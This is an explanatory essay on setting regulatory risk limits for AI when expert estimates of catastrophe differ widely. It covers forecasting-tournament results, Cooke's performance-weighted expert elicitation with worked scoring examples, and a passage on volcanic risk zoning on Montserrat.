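# Setting limits on AI risk when experts disagree about its size

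## What a risk limit is and how far apart the estimates lie

A risk limit is a rule that stops an activity, or requires more safeguards for it, once the danger passes a stated point. Regulators have long used such limits for nuclear power stations and aircraft, and some governments now want them for advanced AI. A limit is either a number or a test, and someone has to decide which side of it a given AI system falls on. The worst outcomes have never happened, so regulators can't count past accidents and have to ask experts, whose estimates differ by factors of ten to several hundred.

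A hypothetical risk limit might require the chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2030 to stay below one in 100,000. In a large forecasting exercise in 2022, the median estimate of that chance was one in 5,000 among AI experts and one in a million among generalists with excellent forecasting records. The experts' estimate was twenty times the limit, while the generalists' was a tenth of it. Both groups had spent months on questions of this kind and had heard each other's arguments.

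### What an estimate has to contain

For the purpose of setting a limit, a risk is the probability that a specified harm happens within a specified period. "A 10% risk from AI" specifies neither the harm nor the period. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which the regulator forbids the activity or asks for more safeguards. A capability threshold is a stated ability, such as guiding a novice through making a dangerous virus, that triggers safeguards or a halt when tests show that an AI model has it. With a capability threshold, the regulator does not have to estimate a probability when making the decision, but whoever chose the ability must have had some idea of the harm that would follow.

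Public estimates of AI risk, often called P(doom) for "probability of doom", vary in how specific they are. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives two examples. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, specifying both a harm and a deadline. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called a figure of 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock addressed vague punditry by tying forecasts to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting, though waiting is little use when the forecast is human extinction.

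Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts where data are lacking. The target question is the question the procedure is meant to inform, and nobody yet knows its answer. Organisers often put it to superforecasters as well as to specialists. A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in some year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

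### The tournament of 2022

The one-in-5,000 and one-in-a-million answers came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts came from several fields, and about 30 answered the AI questions as AI specialists. Over four stages, the participants worked in teams, revised their forecasts and wrote down their reasons. Prizes for good written reasons gave participants an incentive to be persuasive, according to a summary of the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the institute.

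Rewarding accuracy was harder, because nobody in 2022 could check a forecast about 2100. The institute used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. The hope is that people who predict others' forecasts well also make accurate forecasts themselves. There is some evidence for this over short time spans, but very little over long ones.

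The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. AI extinction meant that AI ends the human species or cuts the population below 5,000. These were the medians:

| AI causes | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
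| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The two groups' estimates differ most, in relative terms, for the soonest and most extreme events. Some of that difference probably arises because hardly anyone has practice in telling a one in 100,000 chance from a one in a million chance. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, their published account of the tournament, that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can do with rare or unprecedented events. But the two groups' estimates of the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100 are 2% and 12%, which are figures that people can understand and argue about.

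The two sides argued for four months, and neither materially changed the other's mind. Karger and colleagues remark that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence as probability theory prescribes. They suggest that people look for evidence confirming what they already think, and do so more freely as the risk of an embarrassing result falls. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is decent evidence that the worried participants looked for confirmation, but the sceptics could have done so just as much.

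The reciprocal scores also give the sceptics only limited support. In both groups, people with higher scores gave lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, against 12% for AI experts as a whole. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar acknowledges that this may only be because superforecasters belong to a small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

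Both groups, however, gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various threats to humanity. A tenfold disagreement about the size of the risk can leave a ranking of priorities unchanged, but it undermines a risk threshold, because the threshold depends on the absolute number.

### The panel of 2026

Since June 2025, the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey in which it asks the same people new questions roughly every month. The first three rounds included 339 experts (computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and a sample of the American public. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a worldwide disaster caused by AI that kills, within a five-year period, more than a tenth of the people alive at the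 start of that period. This definition is nearly the same as the tournament's.

The panel answered under two scenarios for AI progress, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks by 2030. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a later piece from the institute, gives the experts' medians without specifying a scenario, along with forecasts of a similar event by four leading AI models.

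| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, no scenario (September 2026) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' 5% for 2100 falls between the tournament's two medians for much the same event, 2.13% and 12%. The panel is a different and broader set of people, so its estimate doesn't show that the two camps have moved closer together. The comparison mostly shows how far the choice of experts can move a median.

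AI forecasters also disagree. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark, so AI forecasts deserve some attention. But the four models' estimates for 2050 varied fivefold, from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

A median also hides the spread around it, which comes in two kinds that call for different remedies. The first is each expert's own uncertainty. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey that asked experts when artificial general intelligence would arrive, supposing that it arrives before 2100. The institute defined the term, roughly, as AI that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals in every desk job at a comparable cost. The median expert gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, a 50% chance of 2050 or earlier, and a 75% chance of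 2065 or earlier, so the middle half of a typical expert's expectations spans 26 years. The second kind is disagreement between experts, which can exist however sure each of them is.

For forecasts of a quantity there is a standard way to separate the two, which *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) applies to inflation surveys. Pool all the experts' distributions with equal weight, and the variance of the pool splits exactly:

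$$\text{total variance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mu_i-\bar{\mu})^2$$

Here *N* is the number of experts, μᵢ is the mean of expert *i*'s distribution, σᵢ² is its variance, and μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term is average individual uncertainty and the second is disagreement. If one expert expects 10 and another expects 30, each with a standard deviation of 2, average uncertainty is 4, disagreement is 100, and the total is 104. Two experts who both expect 20, each with a standard deviation of about 10.2, produce the same total with no disagreement. A regulator would gain a great deal by finding out which expert to believe in the first case, but nothing in the second, where only new evidence about the world would help.

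In the panel's first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues found that 51% of the variance on questions that let experts express their uncertainty came from disagreement between experts, and 49% from the experts' own uncertainty. For example, one question asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from AI-discovered drugs. A quarter of the experts gave central estimates of 10% or less, and another quarter gave 50% or more. The typical expert's own middle range was almost as wide, from 10% to 43%.

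The half-and-half result comes from questions about quantities, such as drug sales or working hours, so it doesn't apply to catastrophe, which is a yes-or-no event. The variance formula is also a poor measure of disagreement about such events. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 10%, their disagreement accounts for only about 5% of the variance, because nearly all of it comes from uncertainty about whether the event will happen. A regulator with a threshold of 1% would care much more about the hundredfold difference between the estimates.

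### Where the spread comes from

Much of the apparent disagreement about AI risk arises because people are answering different questions. In the ninth round of the panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median was 2% for an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by the same date. Estimates from the same survey therefore differed by a factor of about 30 depending on how the harm was defined.

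The philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate for AI and the superforecasters' 0.38% refer to different kinds of event. Ord's figure, which covers roughly the century to 2120, is the probability that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential. That could include a world in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Such a world would not count as extinction in the tournament, where the population must fall below 5,000.

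The time horizon matters about as much. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.35% by 2030 and 12% by 2100, and the superforecasters' figure rose more than two-hundredfold over the same period. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, an estimate of a 25% chance of extinction within "the next few decades". An estimate like this could be compared with a threshold for 2040 or for 2080, with very different results.

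Assumptions about safeguards are easier to miss. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, used a much lower bar for catastrophe, and the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing one within five years. Those estimates assume business as usual, and the same experts could give lower ones for a world with stronger safeguards without contradicting themselves. An expert who doesn't say which safeguards an estimate assumes is forecasting both technology and policy. Some tournament teams argued that the risk is low because regulation will successfully reduce it, and some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A regulator that treats such low estimates as a reason not to regulate undermines them, because they depend on regulation happening.

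Experts still disagree a good deal when they use the same definition, date and assumptions. The tournament set the definition and the date for everyone, but its groups ended up far apart. In a later project by the institute, concerned participants put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and sceptics put it at 0.12%, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Breaking the problem into smaller pieces doesn't seem to be enough to remove the disagreement either. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from access to an AI model, for separate steps of a cyberattack. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, than for probabilities. Part of the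 reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while a damage estimate has no upper limit.

Tournament participants explained their remaining disagreement in written arguments. Doubters said that current methods might stall without new breakthroughs, that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically because millions of people live in remote places, and that nobody would give control of critical systems to a machine they considered risky. Worried participants answered that progress had already been faster than predicted, that there are many routes to disaster and an AI might need to succeed only once, and that people will hand over critical systems because doing so is much more efficient. The point about remote populations is a reason to doubt extinction but hardly a reason to doubt a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, while the other arguments apply to both.

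AI has since progressed faster than the superforecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts did, though the experts underestimated it too. A survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much of the gap in risk estimates comes from disagreement about pace. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225% and the AI experts' was 2%, a ratio of about nine. When told to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, they said 1% and 6%. With the deadline also extended to 2200, they said 3% and 7%. Only 20-odd AI experts answered, and the follow-up questions defined extinction more loosely, so the exact ratios don't deserve much weight. Still, a fair part of the disagreement seems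 to be about when AI would kill everyone rather than whether it would. A regulator setting a limit for this century can't wait for the two groups to converge, and even if it accepted the experts' view of the pace, it would still face estimates that differ sixfold.

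## Weighting experts by tested accuracy

When experts disagree sixfold, one response is to test them and give the most weight to those who do well. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. It is named by analogy with classical hypothesis testing in statistics. Analysts have applied it to more than 100 panels of experts. Its subjects have included airport safety, food poisoning, the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat and the future of the polar ice sheets.

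Besides the target questions, the organisers ask each expert calibration questions from the same field, to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. Performance weighting uses an expert's results on these calibration questions to determine how much that expert's answers to the target questions count. The main alternative, equal weighting, takes a simple average of all the experts' distributions and needs no test.

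### The case for testing experts

Cooke treats an expert's probabilities as a hypothesis that evidence can count against. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten unknown quantities, about nine of the true values should fall inside. Three misses might be bad luck, since even an expert with perfectly accurate probabilities would have three or more 7% of the time. The chance falls to 1% for four or more misses and 0.2% for five or more, according to Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*. With enough misses, bad luck becomes an implausible explanation, and we can reach that conclusion without judging the expert's reasoning.

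People who commission expert advice usually go by reputation, which is a poor guide to accuracy. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publications but not with actual performance. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them can also produce very inaccurate combined estimates.

Testing experts' accuracy matters more when their numbers support a public decision. A risk limit can cost a company a great deal or leave the public exposed, and those who lose by it can fairly ask why these experts' numbers counted. Anyone can check an answer based on the experts' results on calibration questions. Cooke also wants everyone involved to commit to the scoring method in advance, which makes it harder to choose weights that suit a conclusion (Hanea and Nane, 2021, *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical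 Model*). Untested probabilities can lose official support. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted experts' probabilities in 1976 and dropped them a few years later for lack of validation.

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, argues that equal weighting also depends on an assumption, that differences between experts' scores are just noise. Nobody can disprove that assumption without testing the experts. This is a strong argument for testing, but a weaker one for weighting, because an organiser could test everyone, find that the plain average did best, and use it.

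### From ten answers to a weight

Calibration questions should make experts reason about their field under uncertainty. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, don't work because experts do no better on them than anyone else. More usefully, experts on a food-borne illness panel at the US Centers for Disease Control had to estimate how many of the 11,277 raw ground beef samples that inspectors tested for salmonella in 2016 were positive (200 were).

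Experts normally answer each question with their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles rather than a single number. These divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert's probabilities are accurate, the true answers will fall into the bins with long-run frequencies *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Suppose experts A and B each answer ten questions whose answers are percentages. Both give a median of 50 every time. A's 5% and 95% points are always 30 and 70, while B is more confident and always gives 40 and 60. The true answers are 22, 33, 35, 38, 46, 54, 62, 64, 66 and 69.

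| | Below 5% point | 5% point to median | Median to 95% point | Above 95% point | 2*N*·*I* | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average for an accurate expert | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

The last two columns come from comparing *s*, the share of true answers in each bin, with *p*. The measure of the gap is relative information:

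$$I(s,p)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The sum is zero when the shares match *p* exactly, and an empty bin adds nothing. For A it is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45), or about 0.075. For B it is about 1.36.

The next step is to multiply by 2*N*, where *N* is the number of questions. If the expert's probabilities are right and the answers are independent of one another, the result approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of bins, because the shares must add up to one). The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability of a result at least that large:

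$$C=P\left(\chi^2_3\ \geq\ 2N\cdot I(s,p)\right)$$

An expert with perfectly accurate probabilities would do as badly as A, or worse, about two times in three, and as badly as B, or worse, about five times in a million. A did well, since the highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, for answers that fall (1, 4, 4, 1).

Accuracy alone isn't enough, because an expert can score decently with uselessly wide ranges. If all ten true answers fall inside the ranges, five on each side of the median, the score is still 0.55. The second score, informativeness, therefore rewards experts for concentrating their probability. The analyst compares each expert's distribution with a flat one over a background range, which normally covers every expert's answers plus a margin and for percentages can simply run from 0 to 100. If *rᵢ* is the fraction of the background range that bin *i* covers, the score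 for one question is

$$\text{Inf}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

and the analyst averages it over the questions. A's bins cover 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the range, which gives 0.55. B's cover 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%, which gives 1.15. Halving the width of the ranges has roughly doubled the score.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that accuracy reaches a cut-off α:

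$$w\ \propto\ \begin{cases}C\times\text{Inf} & \text{if } C\geq\alpha\\ 0 & \text{if } C<\alpha\end{cases}$$

Even without a cut-off, A's product is about 0.38 and B's about 0.000006, so A gets about 63,000 times as much weight. B can't close that gap by narrowing the ranges further, because each halving would add only about 0.6 to B's informativeness score. That score would have to reach about 72,000 to match A's weight, which would take more than 100,000 halvings. Cooke designed the product to work this way. In real panels, experts' informativeness typically differs by a factor of less than three, while their accuracy differs by several orders of magnitude.

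The cut-off is there so that experts who want a high score do best, over a long run of questions, by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't specify its value, but Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, lists three ways to choose it. Analysts can use whatever value gives the combined distribution the best score, which usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. They can also fix it at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that every expert gets some weight.

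Finally, the analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions for each target question. The analyst can score this average on the same test the experts took, to compare performance weighting with equal weighting. In a common variant called item weights, an expert's weight varies by question, so someone who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar topic counts for less there.

It is important to average the experts' distributions, not their percentiles. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. On the salmonella question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the equally weighted and performance-weighted distributions both had medians close to the true value of 200. Over 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging medians typically gave 1.46 times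 the error of an equally weighted distribution and 1.65 times that of a performance-weighted one. Most of that improvement comes from asking experts for whole distributions, and weighting adds less.

### Thirty-three professional studies

A study of invasive species in the Great Lakes weighted nine experts by their tested accuracy. The experts estimated what the lakes would be worth to fishing, wildlife watching and water users if ships had never brought in foreign species. They also answered 13 calibration questions, on matters such as fish catches and spending on angling, whose answers later appeared in government reports. All nine were well qualified, but their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to less than one in 100 million. Two experts received all the weight, about 65% and 35%. Their weighted combination scored 0.93 for accuracy, compared with 0.04 when all nine were weighted equally.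 The two methods gave similar medians for the damage, but the 90% ranges were on average 34% wider with equal weighting.

This was one of 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015 that Colson and Cooke (2017) reviewed in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Most panels answered about ten calibration questions. Only 87 of the 320 experts (27%) had an accuracy score above 0.05, the level below which statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis. About a third scored below 0.0001. The highest score in a panel was typically 890,000 times the lowest. About a fifth of the panels had no expert above 0.05, though two-thirds had at least two.

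Performance weighting had a higher combined score (accuracy times informativeness) than equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies, or 31 with item weights, when tested on the same questions that set the weights. Its score was typically 3.4 times as high. The one exception without item weights was a study of children's health insurance in Nebraska, which had four experts and gave all the weight to one whose accuracy was just 0.03.

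The same data also give a good reason for equal weighting. Most experts failed the test individually, but their plain average hardly ever did. Its lowest accuracy in any of the 33 studies was about 0.04. Errors in different directions partly cancel, and averaging experts who confidently disagree produces a suitably wide range. An organiser without calibration questions can therefore still get a usable, though probably vague, answer from a panel.

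### Trying the weights on new questions

Performance weighting has an unfair advantage when researchers test the weights on the same questions they used to set them. Ideally, they would test the weights on the target questions, but experts are asked those because nobody knows the answers. Researchers instead use cross-validation, in which they compute the weights from some of the calibration questions, called the training set, and test them on the rest.

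Colson and Cooke preferred to train on 80% of the questions. For a study with ten questions, they averaged over all 45 ways to choose eight for training and two for testing. Performance weighting came out ahead in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be about 0.001. The typical advantage was a factor of 1.44, compared with the earlier 3.4.

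The advantage also came entirely from narrower ranges. On new questions, performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as equally weighted ones but had only about three-quarters of their accuracy score. A regulator who mainly wants to avoid being surprised could reasonably choose equal weighting based on these results. The loss of accuracy isn't alarming, however, because in a later set of 49 studies the average scores on new questions were 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting, and a perfectly accurate forecaster would average about 0.5.

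How to cross-validate is itself in dispute, and the results depend partly on the choice. These are the figures for the 33 studies with training sets of different sizes:

| Share of questions used for training | Studies in which performance weighting was ahead | Typical ratio of combined scores | Chance of this many or more if the methods were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 1.22 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 19 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
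| 40% | 20 | 1.26 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 24 | 1.31 | 0.007 |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 25 | 1.53 | 0.002 |

Training on 80% of the questions is one of the splits most favourable to performance weighting. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) had recommended training on fewer than half of the questions and keeping at least eight for the test. The change has a decent reason behind it, since weights from 80% of the questions are more stable and closer to those a real study would use. But a sceptic could fairly complain that the standard changed in a way that suits advocates of performance weighting.

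The 49 studies partly address that complaint, because the 80% rule was already in print by then. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weighting did better in 42 of them. The 49 include the original 33, so if the earlier results were unchanged, it did better in all 16 new studies.

An older dispute concerns leave-one-out tests, in which researchers remove one calibration question, compute the weights from the others and check how well the weighted combination predicts the missing answer. Robert Clemen, who first asked how the classical model performs on new questions, ran this test on 14 studies. Performance weighting did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, and then no significant difference across 40.

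Cooke replies that the procedure is biased against performance weighting, and illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. If the weights depend on how well each expert predicted the tosses, both experts get equal weight and their combined forecast gives tails a 50% chance. Removing one tail gives the first expert, who had predicted it badly, four times the weight of the second, and the new combination gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Repeated over ten tosses, the penalty grows to a factor of almost 90.

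The bias is real, because leaving out a question always helps the experts who did badly on it. But the coin example is extreme, with only two experts, who hold opposite views. It is a reason to discount the leave-one-out results, but it doesn't show what an unbiased test of those studies would have found. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible division of the questions in 62 mostly older studies, and performance weighting did better in 45. Overall, the evidence modestly favours performance weighting. Most of it comes from Cooke and people who have worked with him, so a large independent test would be valuable.

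### Whether good scores are luck

A high score on ten questions might be luck, and if so, weighting by it would be pointless. Cooke and colleagues call this the random expert hypothesis. To test it, they randomly assigned each panel's real answers to imaginary experts, so that one imaginary expert might get Alice's answer to the first question and Bob's to the second. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies.

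If the differences between experts were noise, the average accuracy of the real panel should exceed that of 95% of the scrambled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Accurate experts give good answers consistently, and scrambling mixes their answers with those of overconfident colleagues. Very low scores were even harder to reproduce by scrambling than very high ones, so consistently bad experts seem to be at least as real as consistently good ones.

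The researchers estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies. Cooke later extended the test to 58 studies with 615 experts and put the share between a fifth and a quarter. An organiser can't easily tell in advance whether luck could explain the differences in a given panel.

The test also can't distinguish an expert who lacks skill from one who is having a bad day. Someone who is tired or rushed will give poor answers throughout a session, and scrambling will break up that pattern just as it would if the person lacked skill. This hardly matters for a single study, because the same person usually answers the target questions in the same state. It matters more for anyone who hopes to identify good experts once and rely on them for years.

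### Few questions and few experts

Ten questions give only a coarse test of accuracy. On average, an accurate expert would have only half an answer in each outer bin, which is too few for the chi-square approximation to work well. Cooke calculated that, with ten questions, a severely overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time has a 46% chance of scoring above 0.05 and a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly accurate one. If the 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, even 50 questions aren't enough to detect the overconfidence reliably.

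Small differences in score can also be meaningless. Hanea and Nane give an example of two experts with identical ranges on ten questions. One of them got four medians exactly right and scored 0.39 instead of 0.83, because the formula counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it. Defenders of the method reply that it only has to catch large differences, which are common in real panels. This is convincing for experts A and B, but not for choosing between scores of 0.4 and 0.8. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 questions when time allows.

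The weights can also change greatly with the choice of questions. In one study of atmospheric dispersion for European and American nuclear regulators, two experts had 77% and 23% of the weight. When the analyst removed one of the 23 calibration questions, the first expert's share ranged from 41% to 100%, depending on the question, and the second's from 0% to 59%. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the general method and not any particular set of weights. The questions are also not interchangeable. Nane and Cooke (2024) found in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* that forecasting performance varied more between questions than between experts. A regulator would be wise to publish how the result changes when each question is left out.

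Performance weighting often gives all the weight to one expert, which is perhaps its most awkward feature for public policy. Across 33 studies, this happened in 13 when weights varied by question (item weights) and in 15 when they stayed the same for every question. Colson and Cooke explain that this usually happens because adding a second expert would only dilute the best one's answers. The other experts still affect the background range, and the organisers record these experts' reasoning. On new questions, performance weighting had a larger advantage when one expert took all the weight (a factor of 2.0) than when several shared it (1.4).

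That is a good statistical defence, but a company facing a costly restriction may not accept that one anonymous person's opinion justifies it. Organisers can avoid this by fixing the cut-off at 0.01 or 0.05 beforehand, so that everyone who passes has some influence. This slightly lowers measured performance but makes the result easier to defend.

Weighting cannot make a panel accurate if none of its experts forecast well. In a five-person study of future antibiotic resistance in Spain, both combinations of the experts' judgments scored below 0.0001 for accuracy. Hanea and Nane suggest weighting experts equally when all of them do this badly, because weighting by performance may give all the weight to the least bad expert. The calibration questions were still useful, because without them the panel's poor accuracy would have gone unnoticed.

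The choice of scoring formula is also debatable. Nane and Cooke found that combinations using a rival score, the continuous ranked probability score, were competitive with the classical model. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compared five measures on 6,864 expert estimates and found they behaved differently. The argument for testing experts therefore doesn't depend on Cooke's formula, although the weight each expert receives might.

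A more basic assumption is that people who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the target questions. But Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. They conclude that both sets of questions should have exactly the same format. This is a problem for catastrophes that either happen or don't, because almost all applications of the classical model concern quantities. A version for yes-or-no events exists, but few people have used it, and it needs many more calibration questions.

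There is little direct evidence on whether experts' accuracy on calibration questions carries over to the target questions. Researchers later learned the answers to the target questions in only two of the 45 studies before 2006, and in none of the 33 that followed. For the rest, assuming that accuracy carries over is a matter of judgment, but it is safer than relying on reputation, which has been a poor guide to accuracy when researchers have checked it.

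## Performance weighting on volcanoes and ice sheets

Researchers have compared performance-weighted forecasts with later outcomes in only a few places, including Montserrat, a small British territory in the Caribbean. After the island's volcano erupted in 1995, scientists repeatedly forecast its behaviour six or twelve months ahead, and their estimates informed decisions about where people could live. Another prominent use of performance weighting is for the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica. Coastal planners need estimates now of how much melting ice will raise the sea by 2100.

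### Where to draw the line on Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat began erupting on 18 July 1995, when about 12,000 people lived on the island. The greatest danger came from pyroclastic flows, avalanches of hot rock, ash and gas that travel at around 100 km an hour and kill most people in their path. Officials closed the areas nearest the volcano, but on 25 June 1997 a flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat* (Baxter, Woo and Pomonis, 1998) reports that all of them had entered against official advice. Interviews with survivors suggested that people had knowingly taken the risk because they had something to gain. *An Evaluation of HMG's Response to the Montserrat Volcanic Emergency* (Clay, Barrow and colleagues, 1999) describes the 21 months before the deaths as the least impressive part of Britain's response.

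Officials don't need very precise estimates of risk if they can evacuate a wide area, but Montserrat was too small to do this. Its northern tip is only about 13 km from the volcano, and by late 1997 the exclusion zone covered more than half the island. In August and September the scientists gave officials probabilities for large explosions, but officials weren't sure whether the figures meant that the north was safe. On 12 November, a British minister told Parliament that new scientific advice raised further concerns about the north, which would need urgent assessment (Hansard, 1997).

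Volcanologists from the Caribbean, Britain and the United States met in Antigua from 2 to 5 December to assess the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat. They debated the evidence on each question and then answered individually, and the analysts combined their answers using performance weighting. The target questions covered the next six months. The combined estimate was about a one in ten chance that 10 million cubic metres of the lava dome, an unstable mound of stiff lava, would collapse and send flows down the Belham valley. The analysts expected such a collapse to kill five people. A collapse ten times as large had about a one in 2,000 chance of happening and was expected to kill 115.

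The hardest questions were about eruptions larger than any in this volcano's known history. For one 100 times as intense as its biggest explosion so far, the scientists could start from the worldwide record. The world's 1,500 or so volcanoes produce about one eruption of that size every 25 years, or on average one per volcano every 37,500 years. The scientists could then adjust that rate, since they had geological reasons to think this volcano was less likely than most to produce such an eruption, though nobody was willing to call it impossible.

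Analysts then used a simulation to convert the eruption probabilities into estimates of deaths. For each event, they turned the best estimate and the plausible range into a probability distribution. They multiplied this by the chance that the event would reach a particular area, which depended on factors such as the wind and the direction of the collapse. Next they applied a range for the share of residents it would hit, and reduced the toll by up to half where warnings or shelter might help. A computer drew values from these distributions 10,000 times and counted the deaths. Baxter and colleagues knew of no earlier assessment of this kind for an erupting volcano.

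They reported each resident's risk in the bands of a scale that England's Chief Medical Officer used for all sorts of hazards:

| Zone (1 is farthest north) | Residents, November 1997 | Yearly chance of death from the volcano | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,088 | 1 in 200,000 | Minimal |
| 2 | 2,248 | 1 in 120,000 | Minimal |
| 3 | 619 | 1 in 5,000 | Low |
| 4 | 134 | 1 in 450 | Moderate |
| 5 | 0 | 1 in 100 | High |

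Each band between the extremes covers a factor of ten, which is a sensible way to present rough estimates but is less helpful near a boundary. A risk only a fifth higher would have put zone 2 at the edge of the next band.

The simulation also compared the thresholds officials could choose. The ranges below come from running the simulation with two upper limits for the eruption probabilities.

| Where people live | Chance of at least one death in six months | Chance of ten or more |
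|---|---|---|
| As in November 1997 | 9–13% | 1.0–1.5% |
| Nobody inside the exclusion zone | 0.35–0.5% | 0.26–0.35% |
| Everyone north of Lawyer's Mountain | 0.18–0.22% | 0.10% |
| Everyone in zone 1 | 0.12–0.15% | 0.04% |

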